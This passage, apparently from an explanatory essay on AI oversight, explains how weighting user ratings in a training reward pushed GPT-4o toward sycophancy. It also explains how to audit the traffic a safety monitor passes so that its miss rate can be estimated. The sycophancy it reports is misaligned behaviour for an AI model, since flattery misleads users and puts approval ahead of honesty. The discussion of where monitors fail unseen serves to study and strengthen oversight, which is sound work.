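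OpenAI has not published the weights given to each signal, but a made-up example shows the effect. Suppose the main signal gives an honest answer 0.8 and a flattering one 0.6, while user ratings give them 0.5 and 0.9. If user ratings have 10% of the weight, the honest answer scores higher, 0.77 to 0.63. At 40%, the flattering answer scores higher, 0.72 to 0.68, so training pushes the model toward flattery even though neither signal has changed.

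More varied ratings might not have fixed this. If users prefer agreeable answers, a reward model that predicts their ratings perfectly will reward flattery.

OpenAI's checks before release also failed to stop the update. The standard test sets gave good results, but none of the tests required for release measured sycophancy. Users in a small trial seemed to like the new model. This was weak evidence because the trial relied partly on the same thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings that had entered the training reward, so it probably shared their bias. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it anyway because the user results were positive. It now says it will treat such behaviour as a reason to block a release, even when the evidence is only qualitative.

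The explanation is OpenAI's own early assessment. The company has not published an experiment that removes one change at a time, so outsiders can't tell how much the new signal contributed. Each change had looked beneficial when tested separately, which suggests that developers should also test changes together.

### Misses that nobody sees

Developers can count every conversation a monitor flags and measure exactly what the monitor costs, but they normally don't review the conversations it passes, so the Google and Anthropic papers give miss rates for test sets but not for live traffic. Millions of users could see GPT-4o's flattery, but someone who gets dangerous help from a model has no reason to report it.

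Developers also choose what to publish. Sharma and colleagues say they omit some details for security reasons, and a company has little incentive to describe a monitor that failed without public notice. Published accounts are therefore better evidence that a design can work with a given overhead than of how often deployed monitors fail.

Labelled audits of unflagged traffic could fill part of this gap. Suppose that 100 in every million conversations are unsafe, and that a monitor catches 90 and misses 10. If it flags 0.05% of traffic, developers can find the 90 by reviewing the 500 flagged conversations, but they would have to search the other 999,500 to find the 10. A random audit of 10,000 unflagged conversations would find none of the 10 about 90% of the time.

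In a random sample, ruling out a rate of 10 misses per million with 95% confidence takes about 300,000 labels with no misses. In general, n labels with no misses rule out a rate above about 3/n at that confidence. Estimating the rate to within a fifth of its value takes about 100 observed misses, which at 10 per million requires about 10 million labels.

*Automated Transcript Analysis for Detecting Flaws in Agentic Benchmarks* (Mohl, Gardner-Challis and colleagues, 2026) accounts for reviewers' mistakes when calculating how many records of AI agents' work to check for faulty tests. If human reviewers notice 80% of faults, about 75 records without a detected fault are enough to rule out a fault rate of 5%. If an automated checker notices only 50%, it takes about 120. By the same calculation, ruling out 10 misses per million takes about 375,000 human labels or 600,000 automated ones. Automated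 labels are much cheaper, but the calculation fails if the checker misses the same conversations that the monitor misses.

Developers can use labels more efficiently by dividing unflagged traffic into groups and sampling some groups more heavily. *The Exclusion Ratchet* (2026), a study of changes to rules for detecting cyberattacks, checks its own classifier this way. It measures the miss rate in a sample from each group, multiplies that rate by the group's size and adds up the results. For a monitor, the natural groups are ranges of the danger score, since many misses should lie just below the threshold.

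Suppose that 8 of the 10 misses are among the 10,000 unflagged conversations with the highest scores, and the other 2 are among the remaining 990,000. Developers label 5,000 from each group. They find about 4 misses in the high-scoring group, which gives the correct estimate of 8. They will almost certainly find none in the low-scoring group, but this only rules out a miss rate above 0.06%, or 594 misses. The monitor could therefore be missing up to about 87% of unsafe conversations, although the true figure is 10%. Most of the uncertainty comes from conversations that the monitor scores as clearly safe. MOOD's guard model scored insecure code the same way.

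How often to repeat an audit depends on how quickly the system changes. If developers spread 300,000 labels evenly over a year, they would have 25,000 each month, and a month without an observed miss would rule out only rates above 120 per million. They would need the full 300,000 every month to rule out rates above 10 per million. At a minimum, a new audit makes sense whenever the monitor, the monitored model or the product changes substantially. OpenAI made five major updates to GPT-4o in about a year, which would mean an audit roughly every ten weeks. Even then, an audit covers only traffic that has already arrived, and the impossibility results for adversarial inputs still apply if an attacker later sends something different.
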